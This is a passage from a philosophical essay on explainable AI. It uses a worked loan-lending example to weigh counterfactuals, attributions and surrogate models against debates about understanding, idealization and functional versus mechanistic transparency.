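The clusters later in the table tend to be more demanding, although Speith and colleagues place intervening and explaining on the same level. There are exceptions, such as a developer who knows nothing about the job and might explain exactly how the system ranked April without being able to tell whether the ranking was sensible. Training a deep neural network does not count as designing, because the person who trains it does not specify how its parts function.

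This approach is useful mainly because it replaces a general demand for understanding with a specific one. If April wants to know whether the company will invite her to an interview, she needs to predict the company's decision. If it rejected her and she wants to do better next time, she needs to intervene. To find out whether the rejection was unfair, she needs to assess how much characteristics such as her sex influenced it. An auditor who checks the whole system for fairness has to assess its statistical behaviour and predict whether it will stay fair. An explanation that serves one of these purposes could be useless for another.

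The philosopher Maya Krishnan has objected to a similar view of interpretability, arguing that abilities are more plausibly a consequence of interpretability than what it consists of. Speith and colleagues largely accept this point for understanding, since they want a useful concept and do not claim to have found the definition. They are less willing to accept that people can have the abilities without understanding. In their view, parroting an explanation doesn't count as explaining, nor does a lucky guess count as a prediction. Researchers can detect both by asking people to reformulate the explanation or to make predictions for a range of cases.

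### What each explanation lets the applicant answer

For the lending model, we can say exactly which questions each explanation covers. The table assumes that the applicant can do the arithmetic, knows the decision on their own application and has no other information about the lender.

| What the applicant has | Changed applications they can judge correctly | Where they get stuck or go wrong |
|---|---|---|
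| The counterfactual "an income of 44 would have been enough" | Income 44 with debt 12 | Cannot say whether a debt of 9 would also do |
| Attributions of −12 for income and −4 for debt, without the baseline | None | Cannot say what any change would do |
| The local surrogate, with its cut-off of 20 | All with debts up to 15, and those with larger debts that score below 20 | Expects a loan for income 60 with debt 18 |
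| The decision tree that includes the debt limit | All | Only on questions about something other than the lender's decisions |

The counterfactual is more useful to somebody who already has some idea of how lenders behave. Suppose the applicant assumes that higher income or lower debt never turns an approval into a refusal. They can then infer that the lender would approve anybody with an income of at least 44 and a debt of at most 12, and would refuse anybody who earns no more than 38 and owes at least 12. If the lender adds that 44 is the lowest sufficient income, the applicant can infer that everybody who earns less than 44 and owes at least 12 would be refused. They still can't tell whether somebody with an income of 38 and a debt of 9 would be approved, because that person earns less and owes less than the person in the counterfactual, and the assumption doesn't determine whether the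 lower debt makes up for the lower income. The assumption happens to be true of this lender, but the applicant did not get it from the explanation.

How much attributions help also depends on what else the person knows. If the applicant knows that the baseline was an income of 50 and a debt of 10, and that the score is a weighted sum, they can calculate that a difference of 12 in income accounts for 12 points, or one point per thousand, and a difference of 2 in debt accounts for 4 points, or two per thousand. Together with the score of 14 and the minimum of 20, these rates give them the surrogate's formula. The second baseline, with an income of 40 and a debt of 5, produced attributions of −2 and −14, which imply the same rates, since 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and 14 ÷ 7 = 2. So the two sets of attributions support the same answers to what-if questions, even though they seem to disagree about the main reason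 for the refusal. For a model with a more complicated score, the division would not work, because each attribution is an average over the different orders in which the features can be revealed.

The surrogate correctly predicts that raising the income by 6 or cutting the debt by 3 would be enough. But it wrongly approves an income of 60 with a debt of 18 (60 − 36 = 24), and the applicant can't tell from the formula that it no longer applies there. Whether or not the missing limit is an acceptable falsehood, it affects Kim's test, because an examiner who asked only about small changes to the applicant's own figures would find no errors.

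Someone can also predict a model's output correctly without knowing how to change it. Speith and colleagues describe predicting as reasoning forwards from conditions to a result, and intervening as reasoning backwards from a chosen result to the conditions that would produce it. Suppose an applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 18, which gives a score of 14. Somebody with the surrogate would correctly predict a refusal. If asked how this applicant could get the loan, they would suggest earning 6 more. That was good advice for the first applicant with a score of 14, but it fails here because of the debt limit.

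People with the decision tree make none of these mistakes. Páez notes that users of a decision tree can reason counterfactually by following the branches that did not lead to the actual output. But answering every question about decisions correctly doesn't guarantee understanding. A printed list of the lender's decisions for every income from 0 to 100 and every debt from 0 to 50, in whole thousands, would have 101 × 51 = 5,151 entries. Within that range, its owner could predict decisions as accurately as somebody with the tree. They could even intervene, by searching the list for the nearest approval.

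Someone with the list seems to understand the lender's model less well than someone with the tree. Wei mentions a line of work that would explain why, in which understanding involves compression, meaning a compact representation from which a person can recover the relevant information. The difference also appears in what-if questions about changes to the model. If the lender lowered its minimum score to 18, someone with the tree could work out that an income of 38 and a debt of 10 would be enough, while someone with the list would need a new list. A good ability test should therefore include questions about changes to the model as well as changes to the application.

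### Whether probing a model is counterfactual reasoning

A person who has no explanation can still change the inputs and watch what happens. In his 2019 paper, Páez denies that this is genuine counterfactual reasoning. He argues more fully in *Axe the X in XAI* that genuine counterfactuals need a space of possibilities, which only a causal model, or lawlike statements together with background conditions, can define. People also need to know which factors nobody could change. A method that changes some inputs and keeps the rest fixed shows how to change the output, but not why the output changes.

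Peter Lipton defended a very different view of manipulation in "Understanding without explanation" (2009). In one of his examples, a scientist becomes expert at using a complicated machine and acquires causal information that they may be unable to put into words. In another, a person learns from an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Lipton thought that explanations have to be explicit, but he also counted knowledge of causes as a kind of understanding, so he concluded that both people understand without having an explanation. The same could be true of a loan adviser who has spent years entering figures on the lender's website and can tell at a glance which applications will succeed.

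Khalifa accepts that Lipton's examples are real cases of understanding, but argues that some explanation would always provide more understanding. He imagines Dan, who has learned to start and stop an oscillator by flipping a switch but may have no words for the oscillator or the switch, and Emily, who can do everything Dan can and also describe it. If putting causal knowledge into words adds to understanding, Emily understands more than Dan. If it adds nothing, Dan could explain the oscillator by demonstrating it, much as someone could explain it in sign language, so he would not be an example of understanding without explanation. Khalifa also warns that the ability to manipulate something does not always bring understanding, since many people can ride a bicycle but far fewer understand the physics.

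This leaves Páez's claim in some difficulty, because it combines two issues. One is whether probing can establish what would have happened in a particular case. Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation", which Speith and colleagues include in their survey, has association on the lowest rung, intervention on the next and counterfactuals at the top. Counterfactuals are usually harder to establish than the effects of interventions because they require holding fixed all the unobserved circumstances of the actual case. Giving a drug to some patients and withholding it from others, for example, doesn't show whether a particular patient who took it would have recovered without it. But the lender's decision depends only on income and debt, so there are no unobserved circumstances. By entering 44 and 12 on the website, the applicant can find out without any theory exactly what the lender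 would have decided about them with those figures, as long as it hasn't changed the model.

Probing must also support answers about inputs that nobody has tried. These answers rest on induction, and the strength of that induction depends on the number of possible inputs. A patient applicant could test all 5,151 combinations of income and debt. But a model that classifies black-and-white pictures of only 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, which is more than 10¹²⁰, so any feasible number of trials would cover practically none of them. Barely visible changes can also alter the classification, so Páez is right about models like this one.

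Páez's argument also counts against a method he recommends. He thinks surrogate models are the best way to understand an opaque model, but a surrogate is usually a product of probing. The computer that fits it does what the applicant does on the lender's website, with more trials and better records. If probing could yield only weak generalizations, the surrogate would be one too. A more plausible requirement is that the person ends up with a generalization that holds for the cases they care about. Buijsman, whom Páez cites with approval, comes close to this when he concludes that a counterfactual helps only if it suggests a reasonable generalization. The pattern the applicant found qualifies, at least for debts up to 15.

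### Changing the input and changing the world

Páez's argument is stronger when the applicant wants to act on an explanation. Wachter and colleagues' format for counterfactuals holds all other variables constant. An applicant can easily do this on a website by entering a higher income and leaving the debt unchanged, but the things that raise a person's actual income often affect their debt as well.

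Suppose the applicant can earn 6 more by taking a job in the next town, but has to borrow 3 for a car to get there. Their income rises to 44, as the counterfactual recommended, and their debt rises to 15. The new score is 44 − 30 = 14, exactly what it was before. If every extra thousand of income costs this applicant half a thousand of new debt, their score at an income of *i* is

$$i - 2\left[12 + \tfrac{1}{2}(i - 38)\right] = 14$$

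and no pay rise will ever help. The statement that an income of 44 would have been enough is still true of the model. It answers the question of what the lender would have decided if the form had contained a different income and the same debt. The applicant needed to know what would happen if they took the job.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, whom Páez discusses, therefore suggest that "contrastive" may be a better name for such explanations than "counterfactual". They argue that advice on how to overturn a decision must account for causal relationships in the world where people will act on it, but admit that people rarely know the full causal model. Páez responds that a surrogate should be "causal enough" for its user, with more detail in science than in everyday settings. But a surrogate fitted only to the lender's decisions cannot supply any of these relationships. The job requires a car,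 but this doesn't affect how the lender scores applications, so even the complete rule doesn't include it.

An applicant could also change only the input, by writing 44 on the form while still earning 38. If the lender doesn't check, it will approve the loan. Páez counts the ability to game a system as a sign of understanding it. An applicant who chose 44 because it is the lowest income that gets approved understands something about the model, but has learned nothing about whether they can afford the repayments.

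## Whether a false explanation can give understanding

The local surrogate for the lender's model leaves out the debt limit, so it is false as an account of the whole model. The applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12 can still use it to work out what would have got them the loan. Critics of post-hoc explanation doubt that false explanations like this can give real understanding. Their opponents point out that scientists routinely rely on false models.

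### Wrong explanations and made-up reasons

As Sullivan (2024) recounts in *SIDEs*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions because the explanations that come with them "must be wrong". Fleisher explains why some error is unavoidable. If a simple surrogate reproduced every output of an opaque model, it would be just as accurate, and nobody would need the opaque model. A lender could then use the small decision tree with the debt limit instead of the original model. So as long as an opaque model is more accurate than any model people can follow, every global surrogate for it must get some cases wrong.

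This doesn't apply to local surrogates. The first applicant's surrogate is entirely correct within its range, but the lender still needs its own model for applicants outside that range. Rudin would prefer lenders and hospitals to use decision trees or linear formulas from the start, since these are often about as accurate as opaque models. Fleisher agrees with this choice where the simpler models are about as accurate, but notes that many developers find deep networks considerably more accurate for tasks such as recognizing images and translating.

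Boris Babic and colleagues made a related criticism in a 2021 article on AI in health care, which Fleisher quotes. They argued that a post-hoc explanation is a rationale that an algorithm generates after the fact, which may have nothing to do with the real reasons for the prediction. People who rely on it get only "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. Fleisher calls this the *rationalization objection*.

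An explanation could match every decision and still be a rationalization. Suppose everyone the lender refuses happens to live north of the river and everyone it approves lives south of it. A surrogate that used only the address would match every decision but give the wrong reason, because the lender's model ignores addresses. Changing the address on an application would expose the mistake. Methods such as LIME query the model about altered applications, which gives them some protection against this error, though how much depends on which alterations they try.

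Some researchers produce rationalizations on purpose. Páez cites Upol Ehsan and colleagues, who in 2018 defended machine-written explanations that are plausible without literally revealing how a system reached its decision. They argued that people also often make up plausible reasons when pressed, and that listeners accept these as giving some insight into the speaker's mind.

### How much truth understanding requires

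Duncan Pritchard's example of a house fire supports the strict view that understanding why something happened requires a true explanation. A homeowner believes vandals burned down the house, but faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard says the homeowner clearly does not understand why the house burned down. According to Páez, almost all epistemologists agree that understanding-why requires truth, although they allow that objectual understanding may involve some falsehoods.

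Moderate factivists, such as Jonathan Kvanvig, require only the central propositions to be true, so a historian who gets a minor date wrong can still understand a war. Models with false basic assumptions don't seem to meet this requirement, since Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, quotes Kvanvig as saying that idealized models give understanding only "in an honorific sense".

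Catherine Elgin rejects the requirement and asks only that a model be "true enough". A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because it departs from the truth in irrelevant respects, or because it is false only in cases its users don't care about. Whether a model is true enough therefore depends partly on its audience. For an applicant who owes 12 and doesn't plan to borrow more, the missing debt limit is a falsehood of the third kind. Henk de Regt, whom Páez also cites on the non-factive side, thinks people show understanding through skill in using knowledge. One such skill is building a simple model of something complicated by choosing the right idealizing assumptions, which are deliberately false.

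Páez replies to Pritchard with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to investigate why a bridge collapsed. Newtonian physics is strictly speaking false, but it would be odd to say that this alone prevents the engineer from understanding the collapse. Páez concludes that understanding-why requires truth only in simple situations where somebody can fully analyse the causes. He thinks machine learning is not such a situation, because the functions are too complex for anyone to reach a true causal explanation.

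The two examples differ in where the falsehood lies. The homeowner is wrong about the cause of the fire. The engineer may be right that a corroded cable snapped, and uses Newton's false theory only to calculate the load on the cable, for which Einstein's theory gives practically the same number. A moderate factivist can therefore agree with both Pritchard and Páez. The bridge example is a problem only for someone who requires every statement in an explanation to be true. It doesn't show that an explanation can give understanding when it names the wrong cause.

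Páez also understates how much truth is available about opaque models. The claim that the lender would have approved the loan with a debt of 9 is true, and somebody could establish similar facts about a deep network by querying it. People can't get a complete account of how a deep network reached a decision, but moderate factivists do not demand one.

### Surrogates as idealized models

Fleisher reconstructs the rationalization objection as an argument with three premises:

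1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the opaque model.
2. A surrogate is imperfectly faithful to the opaque model.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

It follows that surrogates do not provide a significant degree of understanding. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that they provide only ersatz understanding, and Fleisher chose it because it is easier to defend. He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, arguing that it would also rule out much of science.

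One of his examples is the ideal gas law, *PV* = *NkT*, which relates a gas's pressure *P* and volume *V* to its temperature *T* and the number of molecules *N* (*k* is a constant). The theory behind it treats molecules as taking up almost no space and never attracting one another. Real molecules take up space and attract one another, and the law's predictions are poor at high pressure, but a student who learns it understands gases better than before.

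Fleisher takes a more extreme example, about vampire bats, from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that finds no food may receive regurgitated blood from others. Biologists explain how this sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game between the same two players, in which returning favours benefits both in the long run. The model assumes that bats interact only in pairs, reproduce asexually and belong to an infinitely large population. These assumptions remove chance from inheritance, so the more successful behaviour always becomes more common and the advantage of sharing is easy to see.

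Both models work very differently from their targets and make inaccurate predictions about them, so premise 3 does not hold in general. Fleisher argues that surrogates can give understanding in the same way, because LIME offers three benefits that idealizations have in science.

The most obvious use of an idealization is to simplify. A person could compute LIME's linear formula with pen and paper, but could not do the same for a deep network. Idealizations can also show what makes no difference. The ideal gas law sets the attraction between molecules to zero, from which a physicist can learn that this attraction hardly matters under ordinary conditions. LIME similarly greys out the parts of a picture that had little influence. In one case, it greyed out the animals and left the snow, which revealed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the background.

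Idealizations can also direct attention to one pattern by leaving out others that are just as real. The bat model leaves out chance, even though chance affects which traits spread. LIME leaves out what would happen if the input changed drastically. Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who can do more with information about a small change in income than about an enormous change in past borrowing.

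Fleisher admits that it is trivially easy to make a model that is simple and false. He therefore treats these benefits as evidence of a genuine idealization only when the model also makes good predictions and has other virtues of a successful theory.

The lending surrogate simplifies, and it focuses on the trade-off between income and debt for people like the applicant. But it doesn't flag that it leaves anything out. A physicist who reads that molecules never attract one another knows that this can't be literally true, whereas the applicant has no such clue, because nothing about "income minus twice the debt" looks impossible. The omission also wasn't deliberate, as an idealization is supposed to be, although LIME's inventors did choose linear formulas and small changes on purpose. Fleisher's argument shows that a surrogate can give understanding despite being false, but not how many surrogates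 do, and he accepts that successful uses may be relatively rare at present.

### When the target is another model

Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter had already likened surrogates to scientific models in 2019, but they concluded that research on explainable AI should not concentrate on surrogates, because scientific models are very different from everyday explanations and from the kinds that philosophers and psychologists have studied. Páez answers that explanations in the philosophers' sense are unavailable for opaque models, so researchers should welcome anything else that gives objective understanding, as scientific models do.

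The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that a local approximation will be incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst to a person who doesn't know where it stops being accurate. Páez quotes this warning and makes knowing those limits a condition for using surrogates at all. An applicant who had the formula and knew that it stops working at a debt of 15 would satisfy both sides.

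In his later paper, Páez finds the analogy with scientific models less exact. He uses the term *toy surrogate model* for a rule list or small decision tree that non-experts can follow, after the toy models scientists use to get a basic understanding of something complicated. In science, a toy model and a full model have the same target, such as a gas, whereas a toy surrogate's target is the full machine learning model.

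Scientists often use false simplifications because they can't yet do the full calculation, and they expect to put the details back as their mathematics and computers improve. Philosophers call these simplifications *Galilean idealizations*. For example, physicists get a better model of a gas by adding molecular attraction to the ideal gas law. Toy surrogates are not Galilean idealizations, because putting every missing detail back into a surrogate would reproduce the opaque model it was meant to explain.

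Páez also denies that surrogates are *minimalist idealizations*, which he calls Aristotelian and which keep only the factors that make a difference. He argues that many different surrogates can be equally accurate, whereas a factor in an event's causal history either makes a difference or does not. This shows that accuracy is not enough to make a surrogate a minimalist idealization. But a surrogate could still be one, because there are facts about what makes a difference to the opaque model. For example, the debt limit makes a difference to some of the lender's decisions, even if many accurate surrogates leave it out.

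Páez concludes that toy surrogates are valuable as tools because they help people use an opaque model and get different results from it. Two of his examples support this to very different degrees. In one, Jongbin Jung and colleagues devised a checklist for judges who must decide whether to release defendants before trial. The checklist used only a defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court, but on a set of 165,000 cases it did as well as opaque models that used 64 features. However, Jung's procedure fits the checklist to past cases, not to the outputs of an opaque model, so the checklist replaces the opaque model and supports Rudin's position.

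The other example is a decision tree that Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted from an opaque model of diabetes risk. The tree was less accurate than the opaque model, which was a reason to use it to explain the model rather than replace it. Patients could use the tree to see which changes in their habits might lower their risk score. Páez concedes, however, that a surrogate is not guaranteed to use exactly the same features as its target. If the tree used cholesterol as a stand-in for something else, a patient could lower their cholesterol without changing the opaque model's output. Somebody has to test such changes on the opaque model before trusting the tree as a guide to it.

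### Whether the falsehood contributes anything

If people gain understanding from a false model, it may come only from the parts that are at least approximately true. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) defend this view in *Idealizations and Understanding*. They argue that the false parts of idealizations are merely convenient, since they make calculations easier and important features more noticeable.

They test this on the ideal gas law. Physicists can derive a far more accurate equation without pretending that molecules do not interact:

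$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

The term with *B* covers interactions between pairs of molecules, the term with *C* interactions among three, and so on. The ideal gas law holds at low density and high temperature, where the volume is large and the added terms become vanishingly small, leaving *PV* = *NkT*. The accurate equation therefore also shows that interactions make no difference under these conditions, although it takes more work. The false assumption of no interactions is useful only because the accurate equation gives nearly the same result, and it would have misled physicists if the added terms had stayed large.

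A defender of idealizations could reply that physicists might never have noticed this without the simpler law. Sullivan and Khalifa answer with an absurd case in which people can recognize that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by supposing that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein. The supposition helps these people, but it seems wrong to credit it with any value as a source of knowledge. They also suspect that people confuse understanding a phenomenon with understanding a model's content. They call the latter *legibility*, and many crackpot theories have it.

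The lending example fits their account. The surrogate is useful exactly where it agrees with the lender's model. Leaving out the debt limit makes the rule shorter but doesn't help the applicant work out anything more.

With a deep network, a legible surrogate may be the only thing a person can use, because nobody could follow the accurate alternative. Sullivan and Khalifa can accept that scientists need legible models to understand anything. They deny only that understanding a model's content amounts to understanding the phenomenon, or that legibility gives the model's falsehoods any value as knowledge. They therefore don't side with Babic and colleagues, and Fleisher cites them among the many philosophers who agree that people can understand a great deal through idealized models. If Sullivan and Khalifa are right, defenders of a surrogate cannot count its resemblance to the ideal gas law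 in its favor until somebody has compared the surrogate with the opaque model on the questions people will use it to answer.

### A surrogate that agrees with the model on 92% of cases

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and the lender uses the formula without the debt limit as a surrogate for all of them. The surrogate wrongly predicts a loan for 80 people, and is right about the other 920. Its faithfulness, measured by agreement with the model, is 92%. Suppose the applicants divide as follows:

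| Applicants | Number | Lender's decision | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt up to 15, score 20 or more | 600 | loan | loan |
| Debt up to 15, score below 20 | 250 | refusal | refusal |
| Debt above 15, score below 20 | 70 | refusal | refusal |
| Debt above 15, score 20 or more | 80 | refusal | loan |

People usually ask for an explanation after a refusal. The surrogate is right about 320 of the 400 people the lender refused (80%), but about only 70 of the 150 of those refused who owe more than 15 (47%). A single figure for everybody does not show that all the mistakes affect people with large debts.

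The omission is harmless for the 250 refused applicants with smaller debts, including the first applicant, as long as they don't borrow more. The surrogate is useless for the 80, because it predicts that they will get the loan.

The 70 applicants in between are easy to overlook because the surrogate correctly predicts their refusals. One of them might have an income of 40 and a debt of 18, for a score of 4. By the formula, raising their income to 56 would be enough (56 − 36 = 20), but the lender would still refuse them because of the debt. The surrogate gives this person a true reason for the refusal, but they would waste years acting on it. The omission can therefore mislead 150 people, although the surrogate gets only 80 decisions wrong.

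The surrogate can also mislead some successful applicants. Someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 14 scores 32 and gets the loan. According to the formula, they would still qualify for another loan with a debt of 20, but the lender would refuse them at 16. A regulator could not learn from the surrogate whether the lender refuses everyone above a fixed level of debt.

Another surrogate could be equally faithful and do much less damage. One that includes the debt limit but sets the minimum score at 22 would also agree with the lender on 92% of cases if 80 people with acceptable debts score at least 20 but less than 22. The first applicant would conclude that they need an income of 46, when 44 would be enough, but they would still get the loan.

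The positions on factivity mostly agree about these applicants. A moderate factivist and Elgin could both say that the 250 understand their refusals, because the score was the reason and the error concerns cases that don't affect them. Neither could say this of the 80, because the formula doesn't predict that they would be refused. The 70 are harder to classify. Their low score is a true and sufficient reason for the refusal, but anyone who wants to know how to get the loan would probably count the debt limit as central.

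### Telling idealization from deception

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is not the problem, and compares the ideal gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. The model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. As a result, it attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the simplification. Like the ideal gas law's assumption that molecules don't interact, the simplification was a deliberate falsehood that made calculations easier, but it distorted the comparison between farms and roads that people wanted to make.

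Her framework, SIDEs ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations"), includes questions about four phases in making an explanation. The last column shows how these questions apply to the lending surrogate.

| Phase | Main questions | In the lending case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the explanation for, and what does that require people to know about the model? | Helping refused applicants to qualify |
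| Idealization practice | How does the method simplify, and what justifies this for the purpose? | It fits a linear formula to similar applications |
| Ideals and rules | What standards should the simplification meet, and which test shows that it does? | It should leave out only what doesn't affect the decision |
| User-facing explanation | Do people realize that the explanation is simplified, and what it is for? | Applicants must be able to see that the formula fails above a debt of 15 |

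An idealization succeeds if it meets the standards of each phase and the phases fit together. The third phase is the most technical. Sullivan assumes, as a working hypothesis, that explanation methods aim at minimalist idealization, which may distort only what makes no difference. She then proposes several rules for testing this. Write *b* for the opaque model and *e* for the explanation. The *map* rule requires the same output for every input:

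$$\forall x \;\; b(x) = e(x)$$

The *elimination* rule concerns the features $I_e$ that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any set *Y* of them from the full set of features *X* must leave the opaque model's decision unchanged:

$$\forall Y \subset I_e \;\; b(X - Y) = b(X)$$

A third rule, *prob*, relaxes either of these by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold.

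The lending surrogate fails the map rule. It passes the relaxed version at a 90% threshold and fails at 95%, but these results reveal little about whom it misleads. It passes the elimination rule automatically, even for the 80 people it gets wrong, because it uses both income and debt and so treats no feature as irrelevant. The rule detects the debt limit missing from the surrogate only if "owes more than 15" counts as a separate feature. Removing that feature would turn the 80 refusals into approvals, so the surrogate fails for exactly those people. It still passes for the 70, whose low scores would lead to a refusal anyway. A test suited to the applicants' purpose would also have to check the advice they would take from the explanation.

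Sullivan finds that the leading attribution methods, LIME and SHAP (Lundberg and Lee's method based on Shapley values), are at considerable risk of failure. Neither satisfies the map rule. In one comparison of methods that she cites, the best reached nearly 85% agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. She knows of no experiment that tests the elimination rule directly, but there is indirect evidence against both methods. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues made LIME and SHAP produce explanations that hid the feature with the most influence on the decision.

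The second finding is much more damaging than the first. A local method is not meant to match the model everywhere, and the ideal gas law would also fail a map rule, because it is wrong at high pressure. But an explanation that hides the most influential feature fails at the main purpose of an attribution.

Some proponents of counterfactual explanations say these cannot be false, because they come from the opaque model itself. Sullivan replies that such methods still idealize, since they have to select a few counterfactuals from a great many and so imply that the others matter less. She also thinks they often fail because people use them for incompatible purposes, such as understanding the decision and *recourse*, which means telling people what they can do to get a different result.

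If a model rejects a loan applicant mainly because of their race, an explanation meant for recourse has to leave race out, because the applicant can't change it. Sullivan considers the omission legitimate if the lender clearly tells the applicant that the explanation is advice. It becomes deceptive if the lender presents the advice as the reason for the rejection.

Recourse also requires more knowledge of the world than understanding the decision does. A counterfactual that explains the decision may leave out how income and debt affect each other if the model leaves it out too, but leaving it out of advice is a mistake, as it was for the applicant who had to borrow for a car in order to earn more. Sullivan reports that most work on recourse doesn't try to represent such causal relations, and she counts this as a failure of idealization. She sees more promise in a method by Karimi and colleagues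 that uses probabilities when causal knowledge is incomplete.

### When explanation methods disagree

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanation methods often give conflicting explanations. LIME and SHAP, for instance, might pick out different features as the most important for the same decision. Páez notes that even a single method can produce a different explanation when its random sampling is repeated. Fleisher accepts this as a reason to worry that current methods often produce poorly supported models. He doesn't think it shows that the approach is misguided, because the methods are new and scientists also have to choose between conflicting models.

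The comparison with science suggests a way to test his defence. At high pressure, the ideal gas law gives different answers from more accurate equations, because the molecules are close enough for their interactions to matter. Physicists know that this is why the law is wrong there, so the disagreement does not count against it as an idealization. If two explanations of an opaque model disagree and nobody can say why, there is no comparable reason to trust either.

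Some disagreements pass this test. For example, the two sets of attributions for the first applicant's refusal ranked income and debt differently only because they were computed against different baseline applicants.

Other disagreements are about facts. Suppose a small tree fitted to the lender's decisions refuses everybody who owes more than 15 or earns less than 44, and agrees with the lender on 920 of the 1,000 applicants, the same number as the formula. Both surrogates correctly predict the first applicant's refusal. But the formula implies that paying off 3 of the debt would be enough for approval, while the tree implies that it would not. Only one of them can be right, and their equal faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either.

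Querying the lender's model about an income of 38 and a debt of 9 shows that the formula is right about this case. In this respect, people who study opaque models are better off than scientists, though Fleisher says the two groups are in roughly the same position. Anybody with access to a model can enter a different debt, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of vampire bats with one change. People who study models therefore have less excuse for leaving a factual disagreement between surrogates unresolved.

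Sullivan suggests several explanations might work better together than any one alone. Chemists use two models of chemical bonds with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. Using LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together could also make deception harder. Attacks that Slack and colleagues designed for LIME did not work on SHAP, although those designed for SHAP did affect LIME.

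Together, the two lending surrogates contain the lender's complete rule, since the formula has the right trade-off between income and debt and the tree has the debt limit. But somebody has to know which part of each to believe. Predicting a loan only when both surrogates do would wrongly predict a refusal for the applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 9. Predicting a loan when either does would wrongly predict approval for one with an income of 60 and a debt of 18. Sullivan recognizes that finding a rule for combining explanations is a considerable task. She also cites evidence that several explanations at once can confuse people, and thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models. An engineer can check each conflict against the model, but an applicant given both surrogates would have contradictory advice about whether to pay off the 3.

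## Functional understanding from outside a model and mechanistic understanding from inside

An engineer can settle a conflict between two surrogates by querying the lender's model, without looking inside it. Everything the applicant has learned from counterfactuals and local surrogates also came from outside the model. Páez thinks the understanding people can get this way is of a different and more limited kind.

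### What an alarm clock is for and how it works

An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has connected its buzzer to a power source. It also beeps to wake its owner. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld use this example in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding* to introduce two kinds of understanding. *Mechanistic understanding* relies on parts, processes and immediate causes, while *functional understanding* relies on functions, goals and purpose. They argue that the two differ in what is understood and, more tentatively, in how the mind relates to the world.

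Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld count functional explanations as causal, even though they seem to put the effect before the cause. Saying that a fawn has white spots to hide it from predators implies that spots hid earlier fawns and spread for that reason. A functional explanation leaves open how the effect is achieved. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld borrow a comparison from William James, who noted that a wall stops iron filings from reaching a magnet but doesn't stop Romeo from reaching Juliet. Anyone who knows what Romeo wants can predict where he will end up without knowing whether he will climb the wall or go round it.

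Páez takes functional understanding of an opaque model to cover the model's purpose and how its decisions vary with the input. LIME and counterfactual explanations show how the decisions vary, because these methods change inputs and record outputs without examining the computation in between. Saliency maps that require access to a network's internals also provide functional understanding, since they show only how the output responds to each pixel.

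Knowing what something is for helps less with a learned model than with an alarm clock. Somebody designed the clock so that certain buttons set the alarm, and a person who assumes it works as designed will usually be right. A neural network's rule is learned rather than designed, so it can be hard to guess from the network's purpose. The classifier that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, for example, did it by detecting snow. People therefore have to get most of their functional understanding of a learned model by testing it.

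### Páez's objections to staying outside

Páez compares settling for functional understanding to trusting an oracle. His first objection concerns *dataset shift*, which occurs when a model is applied to data that differ from its training data. The model may have learned patterns that held in the past but will not hold in future. Páez thinks people can't be confident that it has captured the right patterns unless they understand, at least locally, how it works.

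A shift can also ruin an explanation that used to be good. The formula without the debt limit got 80 of 1,000 applicants wrong, all of them among the 150 who owed more than 15. Suppose the lender opens a branch in a town where 600 of every 1,000 applicants owe that much. If the formula fails for the same share of them, it gets 320 wrong, and its faithfulness drops from 92% to 68%. An analyst who had read the lender's rule would have predicted the drop, unlike one who had only tested ordinary applications.

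But outside methods have also exposed patterns that were unlikely to last, such as the classifier's reliance on snow. And reading the lender's rule would not show whether people in the new town repay their loans. Looking inside a model is useful mainly because it can reveal dependencies nobody thought to test.

Páez also worries that methods aimed at functional understanding will oversimplify because they cater to what users like and expect. This is a real danger, but examining a model's internals doesn't remove it, because a neat diagram of a network's parts can also leave out whatever doesn't fit.

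His last objection is that if a decision harms somebody and all anyone knows is how accurate the model has been, they cannot decide who is to blame. That is true, but counterfactuals provide more than a record of accuracy. Wachter and colleagues used them to find evidence that a network's predictions depended on race. Still, outside methods are poor at locating a fault. A wrongful loan refusal could come from the lender's policy, a programming mistake or a typing error, and a different person would be responsible for each.

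Functional understanding is still the right kind for many questions. Páez himself exempts film and book recommendations, where mistakes do too little harm to justify looking for mechanisms. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's account suggests a more general reason, which is that functional relationships can survive a change of mechanism. If the lender rewrites its program in another language, the applicant still needs a debt of 9, but an engineer's knowledge of the old code no longer applies.

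This independence can lead people to generalize wrongly. In *Explanation and inference*, Lombrozo and Gwynne (2014) studied how mechanistic and functional explanations of a property affect people's willingness to extend it to new species and artifacts. Páez concludes from their work that functional understanding makes it easier for people to infer that similar inputs produce similar decisions. That inference holds for debts of 11 and 12, but at an income of 60 it fails between debts of 15 and 16. An applicant with only functional understanding can't tell where such a break will occur.

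### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help separate the places where a fault can lie. The last column applies them to a refusal by the lender.

| Kind of transparency | What the expert knows | What it could reveal about a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Which algorithm the program carries out | The lender refuses everyone who owes more than 15 |
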